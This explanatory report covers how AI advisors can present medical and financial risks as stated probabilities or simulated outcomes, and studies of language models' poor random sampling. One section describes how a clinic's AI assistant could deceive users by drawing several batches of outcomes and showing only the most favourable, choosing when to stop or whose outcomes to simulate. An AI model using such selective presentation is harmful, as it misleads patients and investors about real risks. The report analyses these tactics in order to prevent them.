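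If an advisor simulates a repeated risk, each outcome should be a whole course of treatment, because that is what the patient is deciding about. A user who looks at 20 single procedures will probably see no complications. With the same underlying risk, a user who looks at 20 patients, each with ten years of procedures, has a 98% chance of seeing at least one patient with a complication, and will see between three and four on average.

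Plans with many steps work the same way. Suppose a home renovation has 12 stages, each with a 97% chance of finishing on time, and one late stage delays the whole project. The chance of finishing on time is 0.97¹², or about 69%. If the assistant simulates 20 individual stages, there is a 54% chance that none runs late, which would make the plan look safe. If it simulates 20 whole projects, about six will finish late. Showing whole projects can help more than listing the probability for each stage, because a user who sees only the list has to multiply the 12 probabilities unaided.

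### A procedure for choosing the format

The evidence and arithmetic suggest making these decisions in the following order. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and much of it is based on studies that didn't involve an AI advisor.

1. Decide what one outcome is. For a single procedure it is one patient, for repeated treatment it is the whole course, for a plan it is a complete run from start to finish, and for savings it is the full period the user expects to invest.
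2. Give the stated probability as a count per 100 or 1,000. If the user faces one event that either happens or doesn't, this number is usually enough, perhaps with a grid of figures.
3. Consider samples if outcomes vary in size or kind, if several risks combine, or if the user is comparing options with uncertain results.
4. Find the rarest outcome that could change the decision and divide 3 by its probability. If the answer is more than about 20 for a button, or 90 for an automatic display, use exact frequencies instead of random draws.
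5. If the low and high estimates of the probability would lead to different decisions, show a separate set for each.
6. Label the set with its size, how the designer composed it, and whether ordinary software or the language model made any random draws.

The third step has the best support when people compare two options. In one of Hullman and colleagues' charts, two quantities, A and B, rose and fell together, and B was higher than A 85% of the time. People who watched animated outcomes misjudged this frequency by 10 points on average, while those who saw error bars or other static plots were wrong by 60 points or more. The static plots showed each quantity separately, so viewers couldn't see that they moved together. An assistant comparing two funds should draw both returns from the same simulated year, because a bad year for one is often a bad year for the other.

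When a harm is both rare and severe, the stated probability should stay on the screen throughout. If the procedure also carries a 1 in 5,000 risk of death, a random sample of 100 patients has a 98% chance of containing no deaths. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, that chance is still 90%. The sample therefore barely helps the user distinguish the two risks, even though one is five times the other and a patient might reasonably accept one but not the other. A representative set would need 5,000 patients to include a single death.

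People's reactions to such a sample are also hard to predict. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* notes that researchers have generally studied rare events and extreme outcomes separately, although illnesses and plane crashes are both rare and extreme. Since people often give more weight to what they experience than to a stated number, the advisor should give the risk of death before the simulation starts and repeat it beside the results. It should also state that risk separately from any summary figure, such as an average, because the summary can hide it, as happened with the crash-prone stock in the investment replication.

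## Drawing the outcomes: language models compared with random-number code

Any chatbot can describe 20 plausible patients when a user asks it to "imagine 20 patients who have this procedure." Their outcomes will not be random draws from a 2% risk, even if the chatbot has just stated that risk correctly.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simulated patients would be fair draws only if the model put a total probability of 2% on the continuations that describe a complication. Recent tests show that models rarely get such probabilities right.

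### One patient at a time

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between A, with a probability of 70%, and B, with 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate requests. When they swapped the probabilities, it chose B every time. Yet when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the correct split.

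The error measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the observed frequencies. It equals the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, so a model that always answers A when the target is 70% A scores 0.3. Across five targets, GPT-4o's average distance was about 0.5 when it gave one answer per request, and seven rewritten prompts barely improved on this. When it described the distribution, the distance was 0.03.

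Raising a model's temperature setting evens out the token probabilities and makes its choices more varied, but not enough to help here. GPT-4o favoured A by odds of about 2.5 million to one. Jang and colleagues calculate that bringing those odds down to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so Jang and colleagues repeated the test on five other models, most of them newer. The table shows distances from the target, and its last column is for lists of 20 answers written in one reply.

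| Model | 70/30 split, one answer per request | Average of five targets, one answer per request | Average of five targets, lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.4 did best, but it was still a long way off on most targets.

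In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) ran a broader test on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model for 1,000 samples from each of 15 distributions, ranging from a 70/30 split to the heavy-tailed curves that statisticians use for extreme events. A model passed on a distribution if its samples met a statistical test that a real random-number generator would fail about one time in a hundred. When each request asked for one sample, 10 of the 11 models passed on none of the distributions, and the other passed on one. On the 70/30 split, eight models were off by 27 to 32 percentage points, about the same error as always giving the likelier answer.

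Google's more recent models have the same problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability. An attacker who knows the probabilities should get past a truly random guard 75% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected one server so rarely that the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time. None of these studies covers the stronger models that developers have since released.

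If a model treats a 2% risk the way GPT-4o treated the 70/30 split, the user will never see a complication, however many patients they ask for. The distance from the target would be only 0.02, an excellent score, so average distances are little help in judging how models handle rare harms. In an experiment closer to this case, Zhao and colleagues had six models write 1,000 descriptions each of a person in a coat, with set frequencies for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. The rarest ethnic category had a target of 3.4%, so random draws would have produced about 34 such people. Four models produced none, and the other two produced two or three.

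### A list of 20 patients

Models look much better when they write all the outcomes in one reply, as the last column of the table shows. But the model composes these lists rather than drawing each outcome independently. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the same list ten times, and the answers came in almost the same order each time, which would not happen with independent draws. For a fair coin, the model tended to alternate heads and tails. When asked for a list of only one outcome, it did as badly as it does without lists.

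The result is closer to a representative set than to an outcome sample, though the user has no way of knowing that. The approach also worked partly because all five targets fit exactly into 20 answers. A 70/30 split, for example, becomes 14 and 6. A 2% risk does not fit, because one complication in 20 is already 5%. Random draws would differ from user to user, but a model that writes the same list for everyone would either hide the risk from all its users or show them all a risk of at least 5%. None of these studies tested a target this small, so it is unknown which a model would do.

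A longer list could contain the right number of complications, but models often get long lists wrong. When Zhao and colleagues asked for all 1,000 samples in one reply, the median model passed 1 of the 15 distributions (7%) and the best passed 40%. Some of these failures were slight. On the 70/30 split, eight of the 11 models came within 8 percentage points of the target. But when the researchers asked two models for up to 2,000 samples, errors grew as the lists went past 1,000. Gu and colleagues found that some lists repeated every ten values and some were the wrong length.

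A chatbot could also add patients one by one in the same conversation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro generated digits with its full history in the context, it produced 0 to 9 about equally often but tended not to repeat recent ones. If the same happens with patients, a complication would make another less likely soon afterwards. A user might then conclude that complications never cluster, although random ones sometimes do.

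### How training makes it worse

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give good answers. This second phase seems to cause much of the model's difficulty in drawing random outcomes. Jang and colleagues traced the effect in OLMo-2, whose developers have released a version from every stage of training.

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from target |
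|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on answers a program can check | 0.442 |

The version of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions sampled much worse than the original (0.540 compared with 0.203, where lower is better). Extra training alone does not explain this, because a version with much more training on code sampled slightly better than the original (0.168). A likely reason is that instruction training rewards the single best answer. If A is the better answer to a question, a model gets the most reward by giving A every time. This habit helps with questions of fact but is the opposite of what drawing samples requires.

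These comparisons used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, because developers rarely release early versions of large ones. The early versions already sampled poorly, and further training made their sampling worse. Jang and colleagues suggest scoring groups of answers instead of single answers, but they did not test this.

### The pull towards the ideal

Errors like these are more worrying because they seem to hide risks more often than they exaggerate them. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) found that the examples a model gives tend to shift from the statistical average towards what the model treats as ideal.

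In their clearest experiment, Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 the glubbing hours of 100 people, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 45, and a grade for each person. In one version, more hours earned better grades, and in another, fewer hours did. GPT-4 reported the average correctly in both. When asked to pick a sample number of hours, it gave numbers that averaged 46.7 if high numbers earned good grades and 36.5 if low numbers did. When the best grades went to people near the average, its picks averaged 45.

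Sivaprasad and colleagues then asked 15 models for the average, the ideal and a sample value of 500 real quantities, such as hours of television watched a day. The samples fell on the ideal side of the average significantly more often than chance would explain. The researchers also had GPT-4 act as a doctor and give recovery times for patients, and the times were too often shorter than its own estimate of the average. This bias toward the ideal was stronger in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions, and telling the models to avoid it did not remove it.

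An advisor with this bias would simulate recoveries that are too quick, investment returns that are too high and procedures with too few complications. A user comparing several samples would find them consistent, because they would all err in the same direction.

The size of the effect is hard to predict. In the glubbing test, the downward pull was about five times the upward one. The main results also come from GPT-4 and other models of its time. "Pick a sample number" is ambiguous, since it could mean a good number instead of a typical one. But other wordings gave similar results, and "imagine a patient" is no clearer.

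### Repairs that use only the prompt

Several researchers have tried to get fair draws from a model without giving it any other software. The obvious method is to have the model generate a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it is below 0.7. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Every number it produced for the 0.7 target was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it still chose A every time. Numbers in that range would never produce a complication that required a number below 0.02.

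*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapted rejection sampling, a classical technique. The prompt supplies a candidate outcome from a simple source such as a fair coin, and the model accepts or rejects it under a rule designed so that the accepted outcomes follow the target distribution. Across 101 yes-or-no probabilities, this reduced the average error of Llama 3.1 70B from about 25 percentage points to 6.

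An average error of 6 percentage points is still three times the 2% risk in the running example. The method is also particularly weak for rare events. With a fair coin as the source and a 2% target, the model should accept every "no complication" and accept a "complication" with probability 0.02/0.98, or about 2.04%. The model therefore has to make almost the same 2% choice it could not make in the first place.

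Another approach is to have the model write a random string of characters and work out its answer from that. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) showed that these strings are not random either. All six models tested used some characters more often than others, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. Qwen3.5-27B started many of its strings with the same eight characters.

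The paper's own method, dual-seed comparison, has the model write two strings of 16 characters and shuffle each one. At each position, the model writes 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order, and 0 otherwise. It reads the 16 digits as a binary number, divides that by 65,536 to get a number between 0 and 1, and converts the result into an outcome. If the model overuses the same characters in both strings, either string is equally likely to have the later character, so most of the bias cancels out.

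Guo and colleagues tested five models on five distributions, and dual seeds came closest to the target in 24 of the 25 combinations. In 12 of them, the average error was within the range that real random draws would produce 95% of the time. Single strings met this standard in one combination, and direct requests in none. But with Claude Opus 4.6, even dual seeds fell outside the range on all five distributions.

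Small remaining biases can matter for a rare event. Two matching characters count as 0, so zeros are slightly too common. If a model used 29 characters equally often, about 3.4% of positions would match. Even if everything else were perfect, a 2% risk would appear as about 2.4% or 1.6%, depending on whether low or high numbers stood for complications.

This research helps show what models can do unaided, but an advisor that can run ordinary software has no reason to rely on these methods. Guo and colleagues warn against using theirs where money is directly at stake.

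### Describing first, then drawing with code

Since models describe distributions much better than they sample from them, a developer can split the work between the model and a random-number generator.

1. The model writes down every outcome with its probability, the source of each figure, the kind of patient it applies to and the plausible range.
2. Software checks that the probabilities add up to 1 and shows them to the user as counts.
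3. Software draws the outcomes with a random-number generator, or composes a representative set and shuffles it.
4. The model puts each outcome into words without changing it.

Suppose the source divides the procedure's 2% rate of serious complications into infections (1.5%) and second operations (0.5%). The software generates a number between 0 and 1 for each patient. A number below 0.005 means a second operation, one from 0.005 up to 0.02 means an infection, and anything higher means no complication. If the first three numbers are 0.731, 0.402 and 0.013, the third patient has an infection. The model receives the word "infection" and writes a sentence about it. A user who draws 20 patients this way will still probably see no complications, but only because of sampling error, which the advisor can calculate and explain.

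Jang and colleagues tested the central part of this procedure. GPT-4o wrote out the probabilities, and a standard program made 200 draws from them. The average distance from the target was 0.03, about what chance alone would produce with that many draws.

When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run their own code for each draw, the results were almost identical every time. The software probably restarted for each request with the same seed, the starting value that determines a generator's whole sequence. In an advisor, this fault could show every user the same patients. Telling the model to set the seed from the clock worked for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes ignored the instruction, and requests made at nearly the same moment could still produce biased results. Gu and colleagues propose giving models a sampler that continues its sequence from one request to the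 next. The developer should build this sampler into the advisor once instead of having the model write new code for each user. This also prevents the model from rerunning the code and choosing among the samples.

Gu and colleagues also found that larger models can accurately convert a random number supplied in the prompt into an outcome. That could help where a model cannot run code, but software does the conversion more reliably and with almost no computation.

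### The errors that remain

The most serious remaining error is a wrong distribution. In the tests with a 70/30 split, the prompt contained the correct probabilities, so the model only had to repeat them. Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions, without giving it the results. Its estimates differed from the real answers by 0.22 on average, meaning that more than a fifth of the answers were assigned to the wrong options. The difference was much larger, 0.46, when the model answered as 100 imaginary people.

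An error of that kind is far more damaging when the true figure is 2%. Code cannot correct it, and truly random draws may make a wrong figure look more trustworthy than simply stating it would. So the advisor should take its figures from a published study or the hospital's own records where it can, and tell the user when a figure is only the model's estimate. Training for calibration could improve those estimates.

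The wording can also distort a fair sample. A model might give each smooth recovery a warm paragraph and each infection a short clinical line, or describe one infection so vividly that the user forgets the other patients. None of these studies tested how models describe outcomes drawn by code, but models' bias towards the ideal suggests that they would tend to make these outcomes sound better than they are.

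The model also samples any detail it adds. If the code supplies only "infection" and the model writes that the patient was home in four days, the model chose that number, and it is probably too low. In Zhao and colleagues' coat descriptions, the heights should have had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, but the models produced standard deviations of about 1 to 6, so very short and very tall people were much too rare. Imagined recoveries could likewise leave out the patients who take months to get better.

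The safest remedy is to have the code draw every detail that could affect the decision, including the length of recovery, and to leave out any detail that has no source. The developer can write a sentence for each type of outcome in advance, keep the sentences similar in length and tone, and have a clinician check them. The software should also print the outcome and the running count itself, so that the user sees "infection" beside the third patient whatever the model writes.

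## How a selection of true outcomes can mislead or steer a user

Even if software correctly gives every simulated patient a 2% risk, someone still decides which of those patients the user sees. A clinic's AI assistant could run the simulation several times and show only the result that makes the procedure look safest.

Suppose the risk of complications is 2% and the assistant draws patients in batches of 100. A batch has no complications with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the assistant draws five batches, the chance that at least one has no complications is 1 − (1 − 0.133)⁵, or about 51%. The assistant then shows the batch with the fewest complications. Averaged over many users, that batch contains 0.57 complications, so the 2% risk looks like 0.6%. The assistant could instead deter users by showing the worst of the five batches, which contains 3.7 complications on average.

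Drawing more batches makes the trick more reliable. With 22 batches, the assistant has a better than 95% chance of finding a clean one, and a computer can simulate those 2,200 patients almost instantly. If each batch has only 20 patients, five batches will include a clean one 99.6% of the time.

### Other ways to select from fair draws

An assistant that shows patients one at a time can mislead by choosing when to stop. If the true risk of a complication is 2%, and the software draws patients in advance and stops just before the first complication, the user sees 49 patients on average, none with a complication. If it always stops just after the first complication, the complication rate that users see averages 8%.

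The order of outcomes matters when users can stop early. In a deck of 100 patients with exactly 2 complications, an assistant could put both at the end, and a user who looked at the first 30 patients would see neither. If the deck were shuffled, the user would miss both 49% of the time. Order probably matters less if everyone watches the whole set, since Wulff and colleagues found no effect of order in their meta-analysis when experimenters fixed the number of draws.

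The assistant also has to decide whose outcomes to simulate. Suppose two-thirds of the clinic's patients are under 65 and have a 1% risk, while the rest are older and have a 4% risk, so the average is 2%. A 75-year-old could see fair draws from the younger patients, from everyone or from the older patients. The older group is clearly the right one here, but real users also have a weight, a medical history and a particular surgeon, and no group of past patients matches them on everything. Any advisor therefore has to choose an imperfect match, which makes a self-serving choice hard to prove.

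Finally, an assistant can leave the counts alone and describe the safe patients more vividly than the ones with complications.

### How poorly people correct for selection

A user who knew about the discarded batches could in principle correct for them, but people often treat a filtered sample as if it were random, which researchers call selection neglect. Enke (2020) tested for it in *What You See Is All There Is*, under conditions that should have made correction easy.

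Participants in a laboratory in Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer drew at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others only to reach a minimum of three. Participants earned more for a more accurate final estimate. They knew the computer's rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

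In one round, people who saw 150 and guessed "above" then also saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers were missing, and both had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70. Averaging all six numbers with those guesses gives 110, while averaging only the visible ones gives 130. The median answer was 120. A control group saw the missing numbers as 70s, and its median answer was 110.

Over eight rounds, the 74 people who saw selected numbers made about half the error they would have made by completely ignoring the missing numbers. The 38 people in the control group made almost none. The average does not represent most participants, since about 60% were best described as correcting either fully or not at all.

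Nearly 80% of participants gave the right answer when Enke asked them directly for the average of numbers that all lay above, or all below, 100, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. People who had already finished six rounds and seen the true answers still neglected the hidden numbers just as much. Many people also ignored these numbers when the computer hid them at random, which suggests that the numbers never came to mind.

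A one-line hint to consider the numbers not shown reduced median neglect from 50% to 10% and average neglect from 50% to 30%. Neglect was worse when the visible numbers were awkward, such as 104 and 148, even though the missing number was always 70. If these results carry over to an AI advisor, a general statement in its terms of use will do little to reduce neglect. A line beside the sample, such as "4 other batches not shown, with 9 complications", might reduce it much more. A richly detailed simulation could increase neglect by leaving users less attention for what is missing.

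The psychologist Klaus Fiedler and his colleagues have found similar errors in many settings. In *A Sampling Approach to Biases in Conditional Probability Judgments* (Fiedler, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1999), people searched through cases to estimate how likely a rare event was under some condition. People who selected cases by the condition judged quite accurately, but those who selected cases by the outcome saw the rare event far more often than it really occurred, and their estimates reflected this.

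A made-up version of the running example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 60% of patients with complications smoke, compared with 20% of the others. If an advisor shows 50 patients with complications and 50 without, 40 of them will be smokers, 30 of whom had complications. Smokers would therefore appear to have a 75% risk of complications, when their true risk is about 6%.

Fiedler, Ackerman and Scarampi, in *Metacognition*, describe an even more lopsided case, in which people estimated risks from samples where half the cases had HIV, although the real rate was 0.1%. They call this metacognitive myopia, in which people attend closely to the data in front of them but rarely question where it came from. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) likewise attributes such errors to an inability to understand and control for how a sample arose.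 This is one more reason to doubt that users would apply the weights when shown equal numbers of harmed and unharmed patients.

Repeating some outcomes is a milder form of filtering. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) describes an experiment in which people listened to descriptions of four applicants for a room in a shared flat. Applicant B had three good and three bad qualities, and applicant D had six good and two bad. The recording repeated B's good qualities and D's bad ones in slightly different words.

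| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Applicant B | Applicant D |
|---|---|---|
| No repetitions | 46.2 | 59.8 |
| With repetitions | 56.4 | 55.4 |
| With repetitions and a warning to ignore them | 60.4 | 55.4 |

The warning had no measurable benefit. In a later experiment, the researchers told some people that the speakers who repeated themselves had selfish motives, such as not wanting to compete with an applicant for a parking space. This reduced the measured bias from 28.3 to 9.6 but did not eliminate it, and people still recalled the repeated qualities about twice as often as the others. Telling users that the clinic profits from the procedure may therefore protect them better than a statistical warning.

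Selection can also mislead people when nobody intends it. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect, the failure to account for how the results people see were selected, in a game where investors could learn from other people's results. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, so the visible results look better than a typical project. An assistant that shows how past clients' investments turned out would have the same problem.

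### When selection can help the person deciding

A user who knows exactly how the advisor selects outcomes can sometimes learn more from a selected outcome than from a random one. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) study when the highest values from a larger set are more informative to a decision maker than the same amount of random data. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives everyday examples, such as whether an examiner should let a candidate pick the questions. Letting the candidate pick can help the examiner because a poor answer to a chosen question is very revealing.

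Suppose a fund's yearly returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the user wants to know its average return. One random year is typically off by about 10 points. The best of five simulated years is on average 11.6 points too high, give or take 6.7. A user who knows the year is the best of five can subtract 11.6 and get a more accurate estimate than a random year would give, because the best of five varies less than a single random year. A user who takes the best year at face value will overestimate the fund's average return by 11.6 points on average.

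Di Tillio and colleagues state the general condition using the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a value divided by the probability of getting that value or less. Selection always helps the decision maker if this rate is log-supermodular, which roughly means that an improvement in the true quality multiplies the rate by more at high values than at low ones. Selection always harms the decision maker if the rate is log-submodular, the opposite condition. Variation that follows a bell curve meets the condition for helping, but returns with a firm floor and a long upper tail may not. If returns follow an exponential curve with the same standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five has a standard deviation of 12.1 points, so it is a worse guide than a random year even after a perfect correction.

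For the procedure, knowing how a batch was selected changes how much each result should shift the user's estimate of the risk. A random batch is 2.8 times as likely to contain no complications if the true risk is 1% as if it is 2%. For the best of five batches, the ratio is only 1.8, so the absence of complications is weaker evidence of the lower risk. But a complication in the best batch is stronger evidence of the higher risk, because it is 4.8 times as likely at 2% as at 1%, compared with 1.4 times for a random batch.

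These benefits disappear if the user doesn't know how many batches the advisor drew. They also require users to reason correctly, and experiments suggest that many will not. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) tested a related model in which a researcher could manipulate a sample and an evaluator decided whether to approve the result. Participants playing the researcher behaved as the theory predicted, but those playing the evaluator deviated significantly.

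In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), one player tried to influence another by choosing which true evidence to disclose from a larger pool. In a 2024 version of the paper, Farina and colleagues conclude that choosing favourable evidence often distorted communication more than holding evidence back, and that some players who received the evidence only partly accounted for how it had been selected. If AI advisors behave similarly, requiring them to show at least 100 outcomes would not be enough, because they could still choose which 100 to show.

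### Misleading with a number

Stated probabilities can also mislead. In 1995, British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The absolute risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and there were an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year (Gigerenzer et al., 2007).

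An advisor can also describe the same procedure as 98% safe or as having a 2% complication rate, and people often react differently to the two. Listing a risk's components can make the risk seem larger. Hertwig and Wulff explain that people judge the health risks of secondhand smoke more likely when a warning names asthma attacks, lung cancer and heart disease separately. Decimals can make an estimate seem more precise than it is, as when an advisor reports 2 complications among 87 patients as "2.3%".

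A false probability is easier to catch than a misleading selection of outcomes. If a hospital publishes a 2% complication rate and the assistant says 1%, a user who looks up the figure will see the discrepancy. If the assistant instead shows 100 simulated outcomes with no complications, the user can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 2%. Such a batch would occur 37% of the time at a true risk of 1%, 13% at 2% and 5% at 3%. Telling 1% from 2% reliably takes about 1,300 fair draws, and an advisor could still mislead the user by discarding some batches.

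This advantage depends on having something to compare the number with. A risk that an assistant has calculated from one person's medical records may have no published equivalent, and the user's own outcome won't show whether the risk was 1% or 4%. Looking up the figure also does little against misleading emphasis, since "doubles the risk" can be true. Stating the number beside a sample still makes it easier to catch an advisor that is selecting which outcomes to show. If the risk is 2%, three batches of 100 in a row with no bad outcomes should occur only about once in 430 tries.

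### Whether any format is neutral

An advisor that avoids all these tricks will still influence its users, because people make different choices when they see honestly sampled outcomes than when they see honestly stated probabilities. A developer who has to pick one format will therefore affect what some people decide.

Choosing the format that produces the better decision still requires someone to judge which decision is better. Readers of stated probabilities tend to overweight rare harms. Public health officials don't want this when the harm is a vaccine side effect, but Hertwig and Wulff point out that it can help them when the harm is lung cancer from secondhand smoke, because it builds support for smoking restrictions. Such cancers killed an estimated 7,300 Americans a year among tens of millions exposed. A developer who used numbers for smoke and samples for vaccines would be steering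 people in both cases, even if every figure were correct.

Developers can't always choose between formats on accuracy alone, though it seems a more neutral standard. In the German trial with opioid patients, the fact box did better on accuracy and the simulation did better on reported follow-through, so a developer would have to decide which matters more.

Honesty is easier to achieve than neutrality. One practical test of honesty is whether the developer would still use the same format if the developer favoured the other option. A clinic that shows samples for the procedures it sells and percentages for the alternatives fails this test, even if both are accurate.

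Policy researchers have had a similar argument about nudges. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes people's behaviour without removing options or significantly changing incentives. Defenders argue that choices have to be presented somehow, so designers may as well pick a helpful way. Critics reply that this does not entitle designers to push people towards a particular choice. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) propose boosts as an alternative, which aim to improve people's ability to decide for themselves. A simulation that teaches a user how much small samples vary is a boost, while one that a hospital uses because it leads more patients to agree to surgery is closer to a nudge.

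The idea of boosts favours letting users choose their own format. A user who finds percentages meaningless could ask for a picture, and nobody else would decide how to influence them. But most users don't know how a format will affect them, so they can't really consent to its influence. They may also pick the format that feels most reassuring. If there were a "new sample" button, they could even press it five times and remember only the batch with no bad outcomes.

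A fixed default format treats users equally and prevents an assistant from choosing a format that favors a particular answer. It also makes the developer's choice public, so critics can argue about it. But any bias in the default affects almost everyone in the same direction, since few people change default settings.

Showing both a stated probability and a sample of simulated outcomes lets users notice when the two give them different impressions, but a vivid sample could influence users more than the number beside it. Enke's results also suggest that people are less likely to think about what they can't see when the screen is busier.

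The strongest case is for a default format that the developer fixes before knowing which option it will favour, and that users can change. Fixing the default in advance does not make it neutral, but it removes the easiest way to abuse the choice of format. If the default includes a sample of outcomes, a representative set is safer than random draws. For a 2% risk, an advisor that must show exactly 2 complications in 100 outcomes cannot keep drawing samples until one makes the risk look lower.

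### Company rules and the EU AI Act

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models already cover the worst cases. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should not deliberately create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. Presenting the best of five batches as if it were the only one would break this rule. Claude may still choose what to emphasise, for example out of compassion, as long as the result does not mislead. It also should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The constitution treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

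OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, which can include selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts. By default, the assistant also should not mislead users by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding, which would include the four discarded batches with nine complications.

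Both documents mainly govern what a model does, so they leave a gap when other software selects the outcomes. If a clinic's software draws five batches and passes only the best one to the model, the model may describe that batch accurately with no information about the other four. The clinic is then responsible for the deception, and the law matters more than the model's training.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's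 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Hiding four batches is deceptive, and it could change the decision of a patient who would have refused a 2% risk. Whether it breaks Article 5 probably depends on the harm. The case for a violation would be much stronger if an assistant used this method to sell a crash-prone fund to people living on their savings than if it made a sensible operation look slightly safer. Article 5 also separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

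The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be easier to apply when a business is selling to consumers. It forbids traders to leave out important information if the omission is likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if no significant harm results.

None of these rules forbids an honest format merely because it changes what people choose. In those cases, the most useful guide is whether the advisor would be comfortable disclosing its influence. For example, a hospital could tell patients that it shows them a simulation because people who see it seem more likely to cut down on opioids, but it could hardly admit that it had drawn five batches of outcomes and hidden the four with more complications.

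## Training an advisor to report and show risks honestly

Developers have to train an advisor to be accurate, even if laws and company rules forbid it to mislead. An honest advisor needs a calibrated distribution and a display that matches it. Developers need to know what happened to real patients or investments to improve the distribution, but they only need the distribution itself to check the display. Training the two separately is safer, because a reward that works well for stated probabilities can train an advisor to hide rare harms when applied to samples.

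### Why the Brier score rewards the true belief

A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score when it reports its true belief. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an advisor believes that the risk of a complication is p but reports q. The penalty will be (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so on average it is

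p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, so the advisor minimizes its average penalty by reporting its actual estimate. This works only because the score squares the difference. With the plain difference, the average penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p), and an advisor that estimated the risk at 2% would minimize it by reporting 0%.

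The log score is also proper. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows how much a false report adds to the expected penalty under each score when the forecaster believes the probability is 2%.

| Reported risk | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0004 | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0039 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |
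| 3% | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |
| 6% | 0.0016 | 0.0189 |

The Brier score barely penalises an advisor for reporting a 2% risk of complications as zero. In 13% of batches of 100 patients, nobody has a complication, and an advisor that reports 0% scores better than an honest one. The log score penalises understating this risk by one percentage point about twice as much as overstating it by the same amount. This makes the log score attractive for rare harms, although developers have to set a minimum probability to avoid infinite penalties.

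### What calibration training has achieved

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a well-founded answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) also had the model state its confidence, and subtracted the Brier penalty from the score. If the model has a probability p of being right and states p as its confidence, its expected score is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest confidence.

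Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the log score in *Rewarding Doubt*. Training changed only the confidence their model stated after answering. Both teams measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that is always 90% confident and right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 0.30.

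| Training | Tested on | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Same kind of question | 0.53 | 0.03 |
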